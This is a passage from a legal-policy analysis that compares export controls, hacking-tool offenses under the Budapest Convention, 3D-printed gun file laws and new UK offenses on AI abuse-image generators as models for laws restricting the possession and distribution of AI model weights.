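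The moving limit in 4E091 would be especially awkward in an agreement meant to limit how many dangerous models are in circulation. Suppose the agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP outside the exclusive developer and copies 4E091's rules for the unpublished weights that members already have. If a company in a non-member state then publishes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, members could immediately export all their closed models below that figure. Lifting the controls makes sense if the aim is to keep an advantage over rivals, because the advantage has already gone. But a second and third model may have dangerous abilities that the first one lacks.

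Controls imposed by a single country have the further problem that people can get the file from another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that no single jurisdiction is likely to contain models that anyone can copy. It also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips out of the United States in about seven months by falsifying the shipping papers. Model weights are harder to control than chips because they don't have to be physically shipped. An international agreement would help by getting more countries to adopt the same rules, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, also generally exempts software in the public domain.

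Members could drop the exemption for published files. The Commerce Department did this for encryption from 1996 to 2000, when posting a program on a website that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it. Junger challenged that rule. Such a rule can stop someone in a member state from being the first to publish a model, but it doesn't stop a resident from downloading one from Hangzhou and keeping it.

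### Weights not yet released

Export controls would be more useful for models that are still on their developers' servers because, unlike theft law, they can stop the owner from sending the weights abroad. If a French company had trained a frontier model before the agreement and wanted to sell the weights to a buyer in a non-member state, France could refuse an export licence. The same goes for the American allies in Forethought's scenario who threaten to sell weights to China.

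An export control can work quickly when the developer holds the only copies of a model. The Anthropic order cut off all users of two models with one letter. Once the weights have been released, no single recipient of such a letter can withdraw the model.

American export law contains something close to a possession offense. People may not buy, store, use or pass on an item subject to the export rules if they know someone exported it illegally. Unlike section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act, this rule doesn't require intent to benefit anyone economically. If an engineer smuggled unpublished weights to Porto in breach of a license requirement, a friend there who kept them, knowing this, could break American law, though the United States might struggle to enforce it in Portugal.

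Export controls are less effective if the friend posts the file online. It is unclear whether a leak counts as publication under the export rules, since the owner never agreed to unrestricted sharing. If a leak does count, the rules don't cover people who download the model later. Otherwise, prosecutors still have to show that each downloader knew about the illegal export.

Members would also have to change the rules on deemed exports. An exclusive developer would employ people from many countries, and under the current American approach its Dutch and Korean scientists might need licences to work on their own model. Exempting the developer's staff would solve this, but the exemption would have to end when they left, because the controls would be meant to prevent leaks such as a scientist taking a copy home.

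## Hacking tools under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime

Export controls mostly don't restrict what people do within their own country, but the Convention on Cybercrime directs states to punish people for making, supplying and even possessing certain software within their borders. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Budapest in November 2001. By July 2026, 82 countries had joined, including the United States, Japan and Brazil, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*.

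### What Article 6 forbids

Article 6 covers hacking tools and stolen passwords. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that hackers' need for tools can create a black market, and that the law should stop the trade "at the source". It cites a 1929 treaty on counterfeit money as an earlier example of this approach.

Under Article 6, states must make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute, make available or procure for use a program "designed or adapted primarily" for the offense of breaking into a computer, intercepting private data, damaging data or seriously disrupting a system. Possessing such a program is a separate offense. "Making available" includes posting links that help people get such a program. A similar rule for weights could cover shawwn's LLaMA repository, which apparently offered a script for downloading the weights rather than the weights themselves.

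The drafters argued at length about tools that have both lawful and criminal uses. They compromised on the word "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use software. They rejected covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, because they thought prosecutors could almost never prove this. They also rejected covering every program, which would have made guilt depend entirely on what the accused intended.

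The accused must also intend for someone to use the tool to commit one of the four kinds of offense. A collector who knowingly keeps an old virus as a curiosity does not have that intent. Another clause exempts authorized testing and the protection of computer systems from Article 6. Testers would usually be safe without this clause because they don't intend a crime, but they can cite it to a prosecutor.

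States may also require a minimum number of items before possession becomes a crime. The explanatory report treats the number as evidence of intent. The United States uses this option, and its main federal law on stolen access codes sets the minimum at fifteen. Someone with fifteen strangers' passwords probably didn't collect them by accident. The number of copies would be poor evidence in a case about model weights, because one copy is as useful as fifteen and the extra copies may just be backups.

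### Who opted out

States can opt out of all of Article 6 except the requirement to punish the sale, distribution and making available of passwords and access codes. Fourteen of the 82 parties have made a statement about the article.

| Party | What it excluded or changed |
|---|---|
| Argentina, Peru | Possession |
| Andorra | Possession, and procuring tools for use |
| Germany | Possession, and physical devices |
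| Sri Lanka | Possession, and everything else to do with hacking tools |
| Chile, Switzerland | Everything except the compulsory part |
| Israel | Procuring and importing; possession of passwords |
| Norway | Making and supplying hacking tools |
| Ukraine | Making and procuring tools or passwords; some ways of making tools available |
| Japan | Everything that certain offenses in its own law don't cover |
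| United States | Tools for damaging data or disrupting systems; also requires a minimum number for possession |
| Azerbaijan | Treats less dangerous acts as minor violations unless they cause serious harm |
| Georgia | Excludes nothing, and also covers tools that somebody "can" adapt for hacking |

Seven states rejected the possession offense altogether. Argentina explained that its criminal law does not traditionally punish preparation. Georgia adopted the offense, with wording that could cover almost any general-purpose software, including a language model.

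An opt-out does limited damage to a treaty on hacking, because a state that allows people to keep hacking tools can still punish them for hacking. It would do more damage to an agreement meant to reduce the number of copies of a model. If one member state let people keep unauthorized weights, its residents could accumulate many copies, and a single torrent could spread them to the other member states again. The drafters could still follow the Budapest approach by requiring states to criminalize hosting and distribution but letting them choose whether to criminalize possession, which would probably persuade more states to join.

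The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a very similar rule. Article 11 covers making, supplying and possessing hacking tools, requires the same kind of criminal intent, and protects authorized testing. Russia proposed this convention but never joined the Budapest Convention, so the intent requirement has support well beyond the governments that first agreed to it. Governments began signing the UN convention in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Britain signed that day and Vietnam ratified it in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and does not appear to have them yet.

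### Three ways to write the offense

The European Union's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems copies most of Article 6 but omits possession. It still requires member states to punish people who procure a hacking tool for use, which normally covers a criminal who downloads one. The omission matters only when somebody gets a tool innocently and later decides to misuse it. A law on model weights with the same omission would exempt everyone who downloaded a model before the agreement, and those people may hold most of the copies.

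The British offense is in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, among the Act's *Computer misuse offences*. It punishes people who make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it to be used for hacking, and people who obtain one intending to hack with it themselves. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. When Parliament added the section in 2006, under the heading *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in computer misuse offences*, it punished people for obtaining an article only if they did so in order for it to be supplied for hacking. Better Regulation's *Obtaining articles for purposes relating to computer misuse* (2015) shows that the part about a person's own use dates from 3 May 2015.

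Under the British offense, an "article" includes "any program or data held in electronic form", even if it wasn't designed for crime. Britain chose the option that the Budapest drafters rejected, in which guilt depends on the person's intent rather than the tool's design. Model weights are data, so somebody in London who downloads an open-weight model to break into a bank's computers already seems to be committing this offense.

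Under section 3A, a supplier can be guilty without wanting anyone to commit a crime, if they believe that the article "is likely to be used" for hacking. The section does not specify whether "likely" refers to each copy or to all of them together, which could be a problem for a model repository. If a host expects one in 10,000 downloaders to use a model for hacking, any single copy is very unlikely to be used that way, but the host should expect about ten crimes from 100,000 downloads. Guidance for British prosecutors tells them to consider whether the article is widely used for lawful purposes, which would help the host.

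Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes people who prepare a hacking offense by making, obtaining or supplying a program whose "purpose" is to commit one. The maximum sentence was one year and is now two. Three people complained to the constitutional court that this could make their ordinary activities criminal. One ran a company that tested clients' security by attacking their systems. Another was a Berlin professor who gave his students security tools such as nmap, which scans networks, and knew that a few had misused them. The third was a Linux user who had nmap on his computer.

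The court refused to take the complaints because it found that section 202c did not apply to any of the complainants. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009) distinguishes a program's purpose from what it is suitable for. For section 202c to apply, the developer or someone who modified the program must have intended it for crime, and there must be outward evidence of that intent, such as the program's design or advertising. Nmap is useful to criminals, but nothing suggested that its developers meant it for them, so the section did not apply to the professor or the Linux user.

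The security company had also used real malware from hacker forums, which could meet this test. But its clients had agreed to the attacks, so its staff were not preparing a crime. The judges added that a tester may get malware from a dubious forum even if the forum's other visitors probably have criminal plans.

The court assumed, as most commentators did, that section 202c requires less than the direct intent in Article 6. Under that reading, the accused need only expect that somebody may use the program for a crime and accept that possibility. If the professor had handed out real malware, knowing what some students did with their tools, his legal position would have been weaker, but the prosecutor would still have needed concrete evidence that he accepted the risk.

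| Law | Programs covered | What the accused must know or intend | Is possession enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Primarily for hacking | Intends criminal use | Yes, unless the state opts out |
| EU directive of 2013 | Primarily for hacking | Intends criminal use | No |
| UK, section 3A | Any program or data | Intends criminal use; a supplier may only believe it likely | No, but obtaining is |
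| Germany, section 202c | Made or modified for hacking, with outward evidence | Expects and accepts criminal use | No, but obtaining is |

Section 202c can also apply at an earlier stage than the law on hacking itself. Slides from a 2009 congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, point out that attempting to break into a computer was not a crime in Germany, although preparing to do so was. A person could therefore be guilty of a crime for downloading malware they never used, even though trying and failing to guess a password was not a crime. People escape punishment if they voluntarily give up the plan, avert any danger that others will continue it, and destroy the tool or report it to the authorities. Someone who had already posted the tool online would find it hard to avert that danger. This exemption resembles Husak's exception for someone who takes an illegal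 weapon to the police.

### Prosecutions and research

Good international figures on prosecutions for hacking tools do not appear to exist. The best-known British cases involve sellers. As a teenager, Adam Mudd created Titanium Stresser, a service that customers paid to knock websites offline. They used it for more than 1.7 million attacks. Mudd pleaded guilty to a section 3A offense, among others, and in 2017 he was sentenced to two years' detention, which an appeals court reduced to 21 months. Criminal purpose is fairly easy to prove when someone sells attacks for a living, but much harder when the only evidence is a file on a drive.

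The German law worried security researchers from the start. The lead developer of KisMAC, a program for finding wireless networks, stopped working on it in 2007 because of section 202c. The following year, the editor of the computer magazine iX reported himself to the authorities for distributing a disc of security tools with an issue, but prosecutors declined to open a case. The Chaos Computer Club told the constitutional court that the law had caused great uncertainty among companies and researchers, while criminals could still get the same tools from abroad. Germany's main computing society also considered the offense too broad and said software has no clear purpose that an engineer could define.

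The 2009 ruling should have reassured most of these people, but a January 2013 draft text for an inquiry commission of the German parliament still referred to uncertainty at security companies and universities (Bundestag, 2013). The draft recommended evaluating how the law affected the search for security flaws and clarifying its wording if necessary.

Most of this evidence comes from people who opposed the law, and none of it measures how much research they gave up. Still, it suggests that a possession or supply offense can deter lawful users even if prosecutors don't pursue them. Section 202c required intent, and the court could rely on the word "purpose" to protect the professor. A ban on listed models that didn't require intent would give judges much less basis for protecting lawful users.

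### What an intent requirement would leave of a weights offense

A weights offense copied from Article 6 would cover almost no unauthorized weights. The developers of DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3 did not design them primarily for crime. Frontier models are highly dual-use, so the German court would presumably treat them like nmap. The offense might cover derivative models such as WormGPT, which its seller advertised to criminals on a hacking forum in 2023. It is less clear whether it would cover models altered to stop refusing requests, because novelists and security researchers also want them.

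Legislators could avoid this by following Britain, dropping the test of what the developer intended and making it a crime to possess a listed model with intent to use it to commit a serious crime. Police could then arrest someone who had the model and a plan before the attack began, which could be very valuable if the plan involved a pathogen. But section 3A already allows this for hacking, and British terrorism law punishes people who possess any article for a terrorist purpose. The new offense would be useful mainly in countries without such laws, or for serious crimes that they don't cover.

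An offense that requires criminal intent would do little for an exclusive development agreement, because the agreement's supporters want fewer people to have the model, whatever they intend to do with it. If 10,000 people hold a listed model and five of them plan to commit crimes with it, only those five are offenders. The other 9,995 copies remain legal, and another criminal could steal or copy any of them. A company that runs the model to answer customers' questions also commits no offense, although it may be taking business from the exclusive developer.

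An intent requirement would be more useful if it concerned intent to break the agreement. The law could punish people who hold a listed model intending to supply it to others or to train it beyond the permitted limit. Many drug laws treat possession with intent to supply as a more serious crime than simple possession, and section 3A covers people who obtain a hacking tool to pass it on. Such an offense would suit the MIRI draft, which lets people run old models but restricts further training. Police who found evidence of an illegal training plan could act before the sixteen chips had been running for 73 days. Inês could keep her translation model as long as she didn't plan to share it or train it beyond the limit.

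If the agreement also has to stop people from holding or running models, the offense needs either strict liability or a requirement of knowledge, as with some newer laws on gun files and on AI models built to generate child abuse images. Whether a knowledge requirement would protect Inês much better than strict liability depends on what she has to know. She knows that the file on her drive is R1. Because ignorance of the law is usually no excuse, this could be enough to convict her even if she hadn't heard that R1 was on the list. To protect her, the statute would have to require knowledge that the model was prohibited, or apply only after somebody had notified her.

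Researchers would also need licenses or exemptions from the state. A penetration tester can work lawfully with permission from the owner of the target system, but nobody has equivalent authority to permit work with a prohibited model. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after the July break-in, for instance, fits Article 6's exception for protecting a computer system, but an offense based only on knowledge would not automatically include that exception.

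## Computer files for 3D-printed guns

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually of plastic, by following instructions in a computer file. New Jersey punishes people who give files for printing guns to unlicensed residents, and New South Wales punishes people who have such files. Neither law requires prosecutors to show that anyone planned a shooting, so both go further than most offenses for hacking tools.

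### The Liberator

On 5 May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with a nail for a firing pin. Three days later the State Department demanded that Wilson take down the files for the pistol and nine other designs. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, the department argued that the files were "technical data" under the arms export rules, which had once covered encryption software too. Wilson removed the files the next day.

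People had already downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days. AIwire (2013) attributes those downloads to the file host Mega rather than to Wilson's site, so clearing his site left the busiest source online. By 10 May the files were also on The Pirate Bay, a torrent site, as Macpherson (2013) reported in *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay (Update)*. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the site's boast that in nearly ten years it had never removed a torrent because of outside pressure. The State Department acted within three days, which was too slow to stop the files from spreading, but Meta took 17 days to send its first notice about LLaMA.

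### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

Defense Distributed sued the State Department in 2015, arguing that the export rules violated its freedom of speech. The lower courts refused to let it publish while the case continued, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene, as CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records. The government settled in the summer of 2018, agreeing to let the group publish its files and paying nearly $40,000 of its legal costs.

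Washington and several other states sued to stop the settlement. A federal judge in Seattle blocked it on 31 July 2018 and ruled the following year that the State Department had not properly explained its change of position. In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns, and the files for them, to the Commerce Department's export rules. The states sued again but lost on appeal in 2021, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing that kind of decision.

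The Commerce Department does not normally regulate published files, but it generally requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online where foreigners can download them. An exclusive development agreement could include a similar rule for model weights. That rule would not affect an American who downloads the weights from another American.

The dispute also shows a weakness in relying on an agency's discretion. The State Department had controlled these files for five years when it agreed to stop, and only the states' lawsuit prevented the change. If a member state also left control of model weights to an agency's discretion, a new government could abandon the policy without the legislature's approval.

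### New Jersey punishes the sender

In July 2018, without waiting for the federal courts, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under the state's nuisance and negligence laws if it kept publishing gun files for residents. According to Krause's opinion for the Third Circuit, the group took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards for the next few months.

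In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute gun files "by any means, including the Internet" to anyone in New Jersey who isn't registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. The statute covers digital designs that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun, a magazine or another part. Violating it is a third-degree crime, which normally carries three to five years in prison. The clause doesn't specify a mental element, so New Jersey law generally requires that the defendant acted knowingly.

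The recipient commits no offense under this clause. If somebody in Newark downloads a pistol file, the publisher may be guilty, but the downloader commits an offense only if they print the gun without a licence, which another clause forbids.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, put its files back online in 2020 with a screening system that turns away people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. New Jersey, a state of nine million people, therefore changed how the company distributes its files to everyone. New Jersey residents can still look for a site that doesn't screen its visitors.

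The group's lawsuit against New Jersey has lasted eight years, partly because the courts disagreed about where it should be heard. A Texas judge sent the claims against New Jersey to a court in that state. The Fifth Circuit ruled that this was a mistake and had him ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey judge refused. When the Third Circuit ruled in February 2026, it faulted the plaintiffs for saying too little about their files. They had earlier turned down a chance to add more.

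The plaintiffs also argued that "may be used" is too vague, since a file that is useless to one programmer may be useful to another. The court disagreed because the statute covers a narrow category of files, and a jury can decide whether a particular file is able to program a printer, whatever else it can do. A law against a listed AI model, such as R1, would probably survive the same challenge easily, because whether a file is that model is a question of fact. A law against any model that "may be used" to make a weapon would be more vulnerable, because models help with such tasks to very different degrees and the statute wouldn't specify how much help makes a model illegal.

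The judges never decided whether the law would survive if the files did count as speech. Both sides have nonetheless interpreted the ruling in their own favor. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) attributes the defeat largely to "legal technicalities", while Everytown Law, part of a gun-safety group that supported New Jersey, announced that the court had found no constitutional barrier to such laws.

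The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). New Jersey filed its response to the plaintiffs' Supreme Court petition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to take the case.

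### New South Wales punishes the holder

New South Wales' *Firearms and Weapons Prohibition Legislation Amendment Act 2015* added section 51F to the Firearms Act 1996, making it a crime to possess a "digital blueprint" for making a gun on a 3D printer or an electronic milling machine. Licensed gun makers and police staff are exempt. Singapore's Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Act 2021 also makes it a crime to possess gun blueprints without authorization.

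The prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the accused meant to do with the file, or even that they knew they had it. The accused can escape conviction by proving one of the following:

- They didn't know they possessed the blueprint and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know.
- It arrived unsolicited, and they took reasonable steps to get rid of it once they realised what it was.
- Having it helped to enforce the law or administer justice.
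- They needed it for research that the Attorney General had approved in writing.

O'Brien Solicitors' *3D printed guns NSW* confirms that the maximum sentence is still 14 years. The table compares it with the maximum sentences for the guns themselves, using figures from the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Firearms and prohibited weapons offences*. Prohibited firearms include most self-loading rifles.

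| Offense in New South Wales, without a licence | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Possessing an ordinary firearm | 5 years |
| Making an ordinary firearm | 10 years |
| Possessing a digital blueprint for any firearm | 14 years |
| Possessing a pistol or prohibited firearm | 14 years |
| Making a pistol or prohibited firearm | 20 years |

Someone with a blueprint for a bolt-action rifle therefore risks a longer sentence than someone who makes the rifle. One file can produce any number of guns, which could justify the longer sentence, but the person who made the rifle presumably had the file too. The difference matters less in practice because most of these cases go to a magistrate, who can't impose more than two years for a single offense.

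Suppose a country copied section 51F and replaced "digital blueprint" with "listed AI model". Inês, the translator, has copies of her model on her own drive, on a rented server and with a backup company. She would possess all three, because the section treats control of a file on someone else's computer as possession, even if the computer is abroad. The backup company would also possess the copy it stores, because it owns the storage device that holds the file. If her backups are encrypted, the company could probably prove that it had no way of knowing they contained the model.

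Inês, however, knows the model is on her drive, so not having heard about the law wouldn't help her. Even if she deleted every copy as soon as she heard, she would have no defense for the earlier period, because the defense for people who get rid of a file applies only if they never asked for it. The 2015 Act took effect the day it received assent, four weeks after it was introduced in Parliament, with no grace period.

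New South Wales legislators have also considered an offense based on purpose. A bill described by NSW Parliament would punish knowingly taking part in unlicensed gun making with up to 20 years in prison. Taking part can include possessing a "firearm precursor" for that purpose. This is closer to the British approach to hacking tools and would not punish collectors.

### Australia's 2026 laws

After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach on 14 December 2025, Australian governments agreed to tighten their gun laws. South Australia's ban on possessing gun blueprints took effect on 31 January 2026 and carries a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison or a fine of A$75,000, according to Talon Legal's *New 3D Firearm Blueprint Offences in SA* (2026). A bill in the Australian Capital Territory proposed a similar offense, according to the ACT Government.

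Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism (Firearms and Customs Laws) Act 2026* added federal offenses for accessing, sharing, advertising or possessing "firearms and explosives manufacture material" obtained or sent over the internet or a phone network. The offenses also cover sending someone a link to such material.

| | New Jersey | New South Wales | Australia (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|
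| Forbidden act | Distributing | Possessing | Accessing, sharing or possessing |
| Mental element | Knowledge, by default | None for the prosecutor to prove; ignorance is a defense | Recklessness about what the material is |
| Main exemptions | Recipients licensed to make guns | Licensed makers, police staff, pre-approved research | Licensed makers, officials, reasonable research |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 14 years | 5 years |

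The federal law is less strict than section 51F in two ways. Recklessness in Australian law means taking an unjustifiable risk that one is aware of, so someone who has no idea what a file contains isn't guilty. Academics also don't need the Attorney General's approval, as long as their conduct is reasonable and either necessary for their research or helpful to it.

The federal possession offense applies only if the accused got the material over a network, and the prosecutor may have no record of that. Once the prosecutor has proved the rest of the offense, the law therefore presumes that the material came over a network, and the accused has to show otherwise. A similar presumption would be useful to anyone drafting a law on weights. If Senator Hawley's import ban had included one, Rui would have had to prove that he got R1 from his sister.

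The drafters also dealt with incomplete files. Section 51F refers to blueprints for a firearm, so a person with the file for a single part might argue that the section doesn't apply. The federal law names gun parts and magazines, and lets a court consider separate files together if that is reasonable. It applies even if nobody could make a working gun from the material. Without a similar rule, it would be unclear whether a weights law covered Vicuna's file of differences or the single listed piece of numbat.

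The offenses took effect on 18 February, 28 days after the Act became law, and they cover material obtained before that date. The NRAA, a target shooters' association, feared that its members could be charged just for looking up gun parts and ammunition loading online (NRAA (2026)). It was partly reassured by the official explanation of the bill, which sets out the exclusions, but still thought the law too broad.

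### How police found the files

Two known prosecutions under section 51F began with an investigation of something other than a file.

Sicen Sun, a Sydney man who made replica guns on a 3D printer, was the first person in New South Wales to face the charge, according to SBS's *NSW man facing jail over 3D-printed guns*. Police arrested him in 2017 after he advertised one on Facebook for $1 million, negotiable. He pleaded guilty to possessing a blueprint, making a pistol and possessing a pistol without authorization. He told the court that he only wanted props for dressing up as fictional characters. SBS's *NSW man faces court over 3D-printed guns* mentions a submachine gun from the science fiction series *Stargate*.

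The other case involved a 26-year-old man from the city of Orange. Counter-terrorism officers were investigating imports of gun parts by an alleged supporter of violent extremism. They searched his phone under a warrant and allegedly found a blueprint. The Australian Federal Police's *Man charged by NSW JCTT for possessing plans for firearms* (2021) lists no other charge.

These cases show both what Dubber dislikes about possession offenses and why police want them. In Orange, officers were worried about a possible extremist with gun parts, and they announced a charge that a single file could prove. If their suspicions were right, the law let them act before anyone was hurt. In Sydney, the file charge added little because the printed guns were evidence enough. O'Brien Solicitors reports that police often lay charges for files and guns together.

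Prosecutors can also use files and videos as evidence without charging anyone for having them. In the Supreme Court of Tasmania's *EVANS, D J*, a man's phone contained a video of a hand holding a printed pistol, and a tattoo on one finger matched one of his. The judge sentenced him for making gun parts.

Possession of weights would be harder to discover in this way, because running a model at home produces text rather than a gun that the person may carry, sell or boast about. The best physical clue would be a purchase of expensive chips, but even that wouldn't reveal which model the buyer runs.

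### The printer and the chips

A government can also regulate 3D printers, either instead of gun files or alongside them. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed making it a crime to sell, share or possess gun files without a licence, and requiring printer manufacturers to build in technology that blocks the printing of guns. Legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills on blocking technology around the same time.

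A blocking printer would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and refuse to print a match. Recognizing gun parts is difficult because a barrel is a tube, and many harmless objects contain tubes. A determined user could alter the shape slightly, print the part in two pieces and glue them together, or replace the printer's software. Millions of older printers have no such feature. Blocking might still stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design and tries to print it unchanged.

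Hardware rules look more promising for frontier models than for printed guns because the hardware is much rarer. In 2013 a popular desktop 3D printer, the MakerBot Replicator 2, cost $2,199, and basic printers now cost a few hundred dollars. The seven H100s needed to run a trillion-weight model cost about a hundred times as much as the MakerBot. Only a few companies make such chips, and most of their customers are businesses that a regulator could identify. If the models of concern were small enough to run on a gaming computer, a regulator would face much the same problem as with 3D printers.

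Chips could in principle compare a model's weights with fingerprints of prohibited models, much as a printer that blocks gun parts compares designs with a library of known ones. Weights are probably easier to recognise than gun parts, because a fine-tuned copy still closely resembles the original. But fingerprints wouldn't detect a distilled model, just as the library wouldn't detect a new gun design.

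### One use or many

The Liberator file is for printing a Liberator pistol. Somebody may keep it out of curiosity or for research, but a court can usually infer its purpose without any evidence about the owner. A ban on possessing it also takes little away from lawful users. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, can translate manuals, answer Airbnb's customers and analyse a cyberattack. Possession of its weights is almost no evidence of what the owner intends, and a ban would take away all the lawful uses along with the dangerous ones.

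Australia's federal law may already blur this distinction. Its definition includes material that "supports or facilitates" the manufacture of a gun, a bomb or another lethal device, even if the material's main intended purpose is different. The law takes its meaning of "lethal device" from a treaty on terrorist bombings, whose definition includes weapons that release toxic chemicals or biological agents. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model that has had no safety training, knowing that it will explain how to make such devices, might seem to fit the wording.

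Their lawyer could argue that the weights contain no instructions until a user runs the model and asks for some, and that Parliament had blueprints and bomb manuals in mind. A court would probably look for a limit of this kind, because otherwise many Australian companies could be committing a crime by running ordinary business software. No court appears to have considered the question.

Exemptions are also much simpler for gun files. Australian states already license gun makers, so a sentence or two of legislation can exempt the people who need blueprints. Businesses don't need a licence to run language models, so a country that copied these laws for model weights would have to create a licensing system for every company and researcher with a good reason to keep a listed model. It would also have to decide whether uses such as translating manuals qualify.

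## AI models built to generate child abuse images

Britain has passed a law against possessing AI tools made or adapted to generate child abuse images. It appears to be the first law against possessing a kind of AI model, and Parent Zone's *New laws to clamp down on AI-generated sexual abuse* calls the UK the first country to create such an offense. Unlike a ban on unauthorized weights, the offense depends on the model's purpose rather than on who trained it or how much computation they used.

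### The British offense

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section makes it an offense to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The section also covers things made to "facilitate" the creation of these images, which probably includes a small add-on file that works only with another model. A minister told the House of Lords that the clause criminalizes AI image generators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), but the final text does not mention AI.

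The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for possessing an abuse photograph. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. The offense applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, and a company's directors are also guilty if they consented to or connived at the offense.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but the offense did not take effect that day. Section 255 lets the government choose the start date for England and Wales, and lets the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland do the same for near-identical offenses there. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, noted in July that only part of the Act had taken effect. On 25 August, the official text still marked all three offenses as not in force.

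### Defenses and authorized testing

The prosecutor has to show that the accused possessed the tool and that somebody made or adapted it for the forbidden use. The section doesn't expressly require proof that the accused knew this. As with the gun-file law in New South Wales, it is mostly up to the accused to prove a defense:

- They did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it.
- Somebody sent it to them unasked, and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
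- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
- They were doing official work for the intelligence services or Ofcom, the communications regulator.

There is no general defense of having a legitimate reason, although the same Act provides one for possessing certain kinds of extreme pornography. An academic who studied these tools would have to get official permission or show that the work was meant to prevent or detect crime.

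The ignorance defense covers possessing and supplying but not making. English courts have held since *R v Bowden* (1999) that downloading an abuse image counts as "making" one, because it creates a new copy. If they treated model files the same way, a downloader might lose the defense. The accused could argue that section 46A punishes only people who make something "for use" in creating these images, which suggests that the maker must have had that purpose.

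Testing whether an image model's safeguards work involves trying to make it produce illegal images. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), from the government's technology department (DSIT), explained that developers could not do this because creating and possessing the images was a crime. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* therefore lets ministers authorize testers and give them a defense. DSIT named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets abuse images taken down, as possible testers.

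Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees and withdraw it. The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but nobody can use the defense until ministers make the detailed regulations. The government added the scheme only in November 2025, nine months after introducing the bill. A law on weights would need a similar scheme from the start, because the agency listing prohibited models would have to hold and run them.

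### Hosts, and a milder offense for adult images

An internet service doesn't commit the offense by carrying a user's data across its network. If a user uploads a generator and the service stores it, the service is protected as long as it didn't know what the file was at the time and removes it promptly on finding out. Section 46A does not require hosts to search for these files. A backup company with an encrypted copy would therefore be protected without having to prove that it didn't know what the file was, as it would have to in New South Wales.

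Parliament also created two related offenses in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 99 covers tools that generate fake intimate images of adults, and section 77 covers people who run or help to run internet services in order to facilitate child abuse.

| | Child abuse image generators | Adult intimate image generators | Internet services for child abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Making, adapting, supplying | Running, maintaining or moderating a service, or helping people share content on it |
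| Mental element | None expressly stated for possession; ignorance is a defense | A reasonable person would think the tool was for this use | Intends to facilitate child abuse |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Status | Not in force on 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |

The adult offense does not punish people for just having the tool. One likely reason is that adults can consent to such images, so the tool has lawful uses. Suppliers also have a defense if they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from making images without consent. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts. A developer who publishes the weights can't do either, and would have to persuade a court that safeguards users can remove were all it could reasonably have provided.

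### A general model that somebody could misuse

English law has used the phrase "made or adapted for use" since at least 1953, when Parliament banned carrying offensive weapons in public. The 1953 law covers objects made for causing injury (such as a knuckleduster), objects adapted for it (such as a deliberately broken bottle), and any other object the carrier intends to use as a weapon (such as a kitchen knife). Section 46A has no equivalent of the third category, so an ordinary image model does not become an illegal generator when someone downloads it and plans to misuse it. That person commits a crime when they generate an illegal image, or perhaps when they try to.

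Someone who fine-tunes a model on abuse images is guilty of adapting it, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy of the result is also guilty. The case is harder if a hobbyist removes an image model's safeguards because they dislike censorship, but knows that a few users will make illegal images with it. Unlike the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking tools, section 46A doesn't specify whether the forbidden use has to be the main one. A court would probably look for evidence of the hobbyist's purpose in the model's name, advertising and training data, since the weights don't show it.

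Language models raise a similar question under section 75, which extends an older ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" to advice on creating abuse images. A model with no safety training might give such advice if asked, and the question is whether its weights already "contain" it. Much the same question arises over whether Australia's ban on bomb-making material covers language models.

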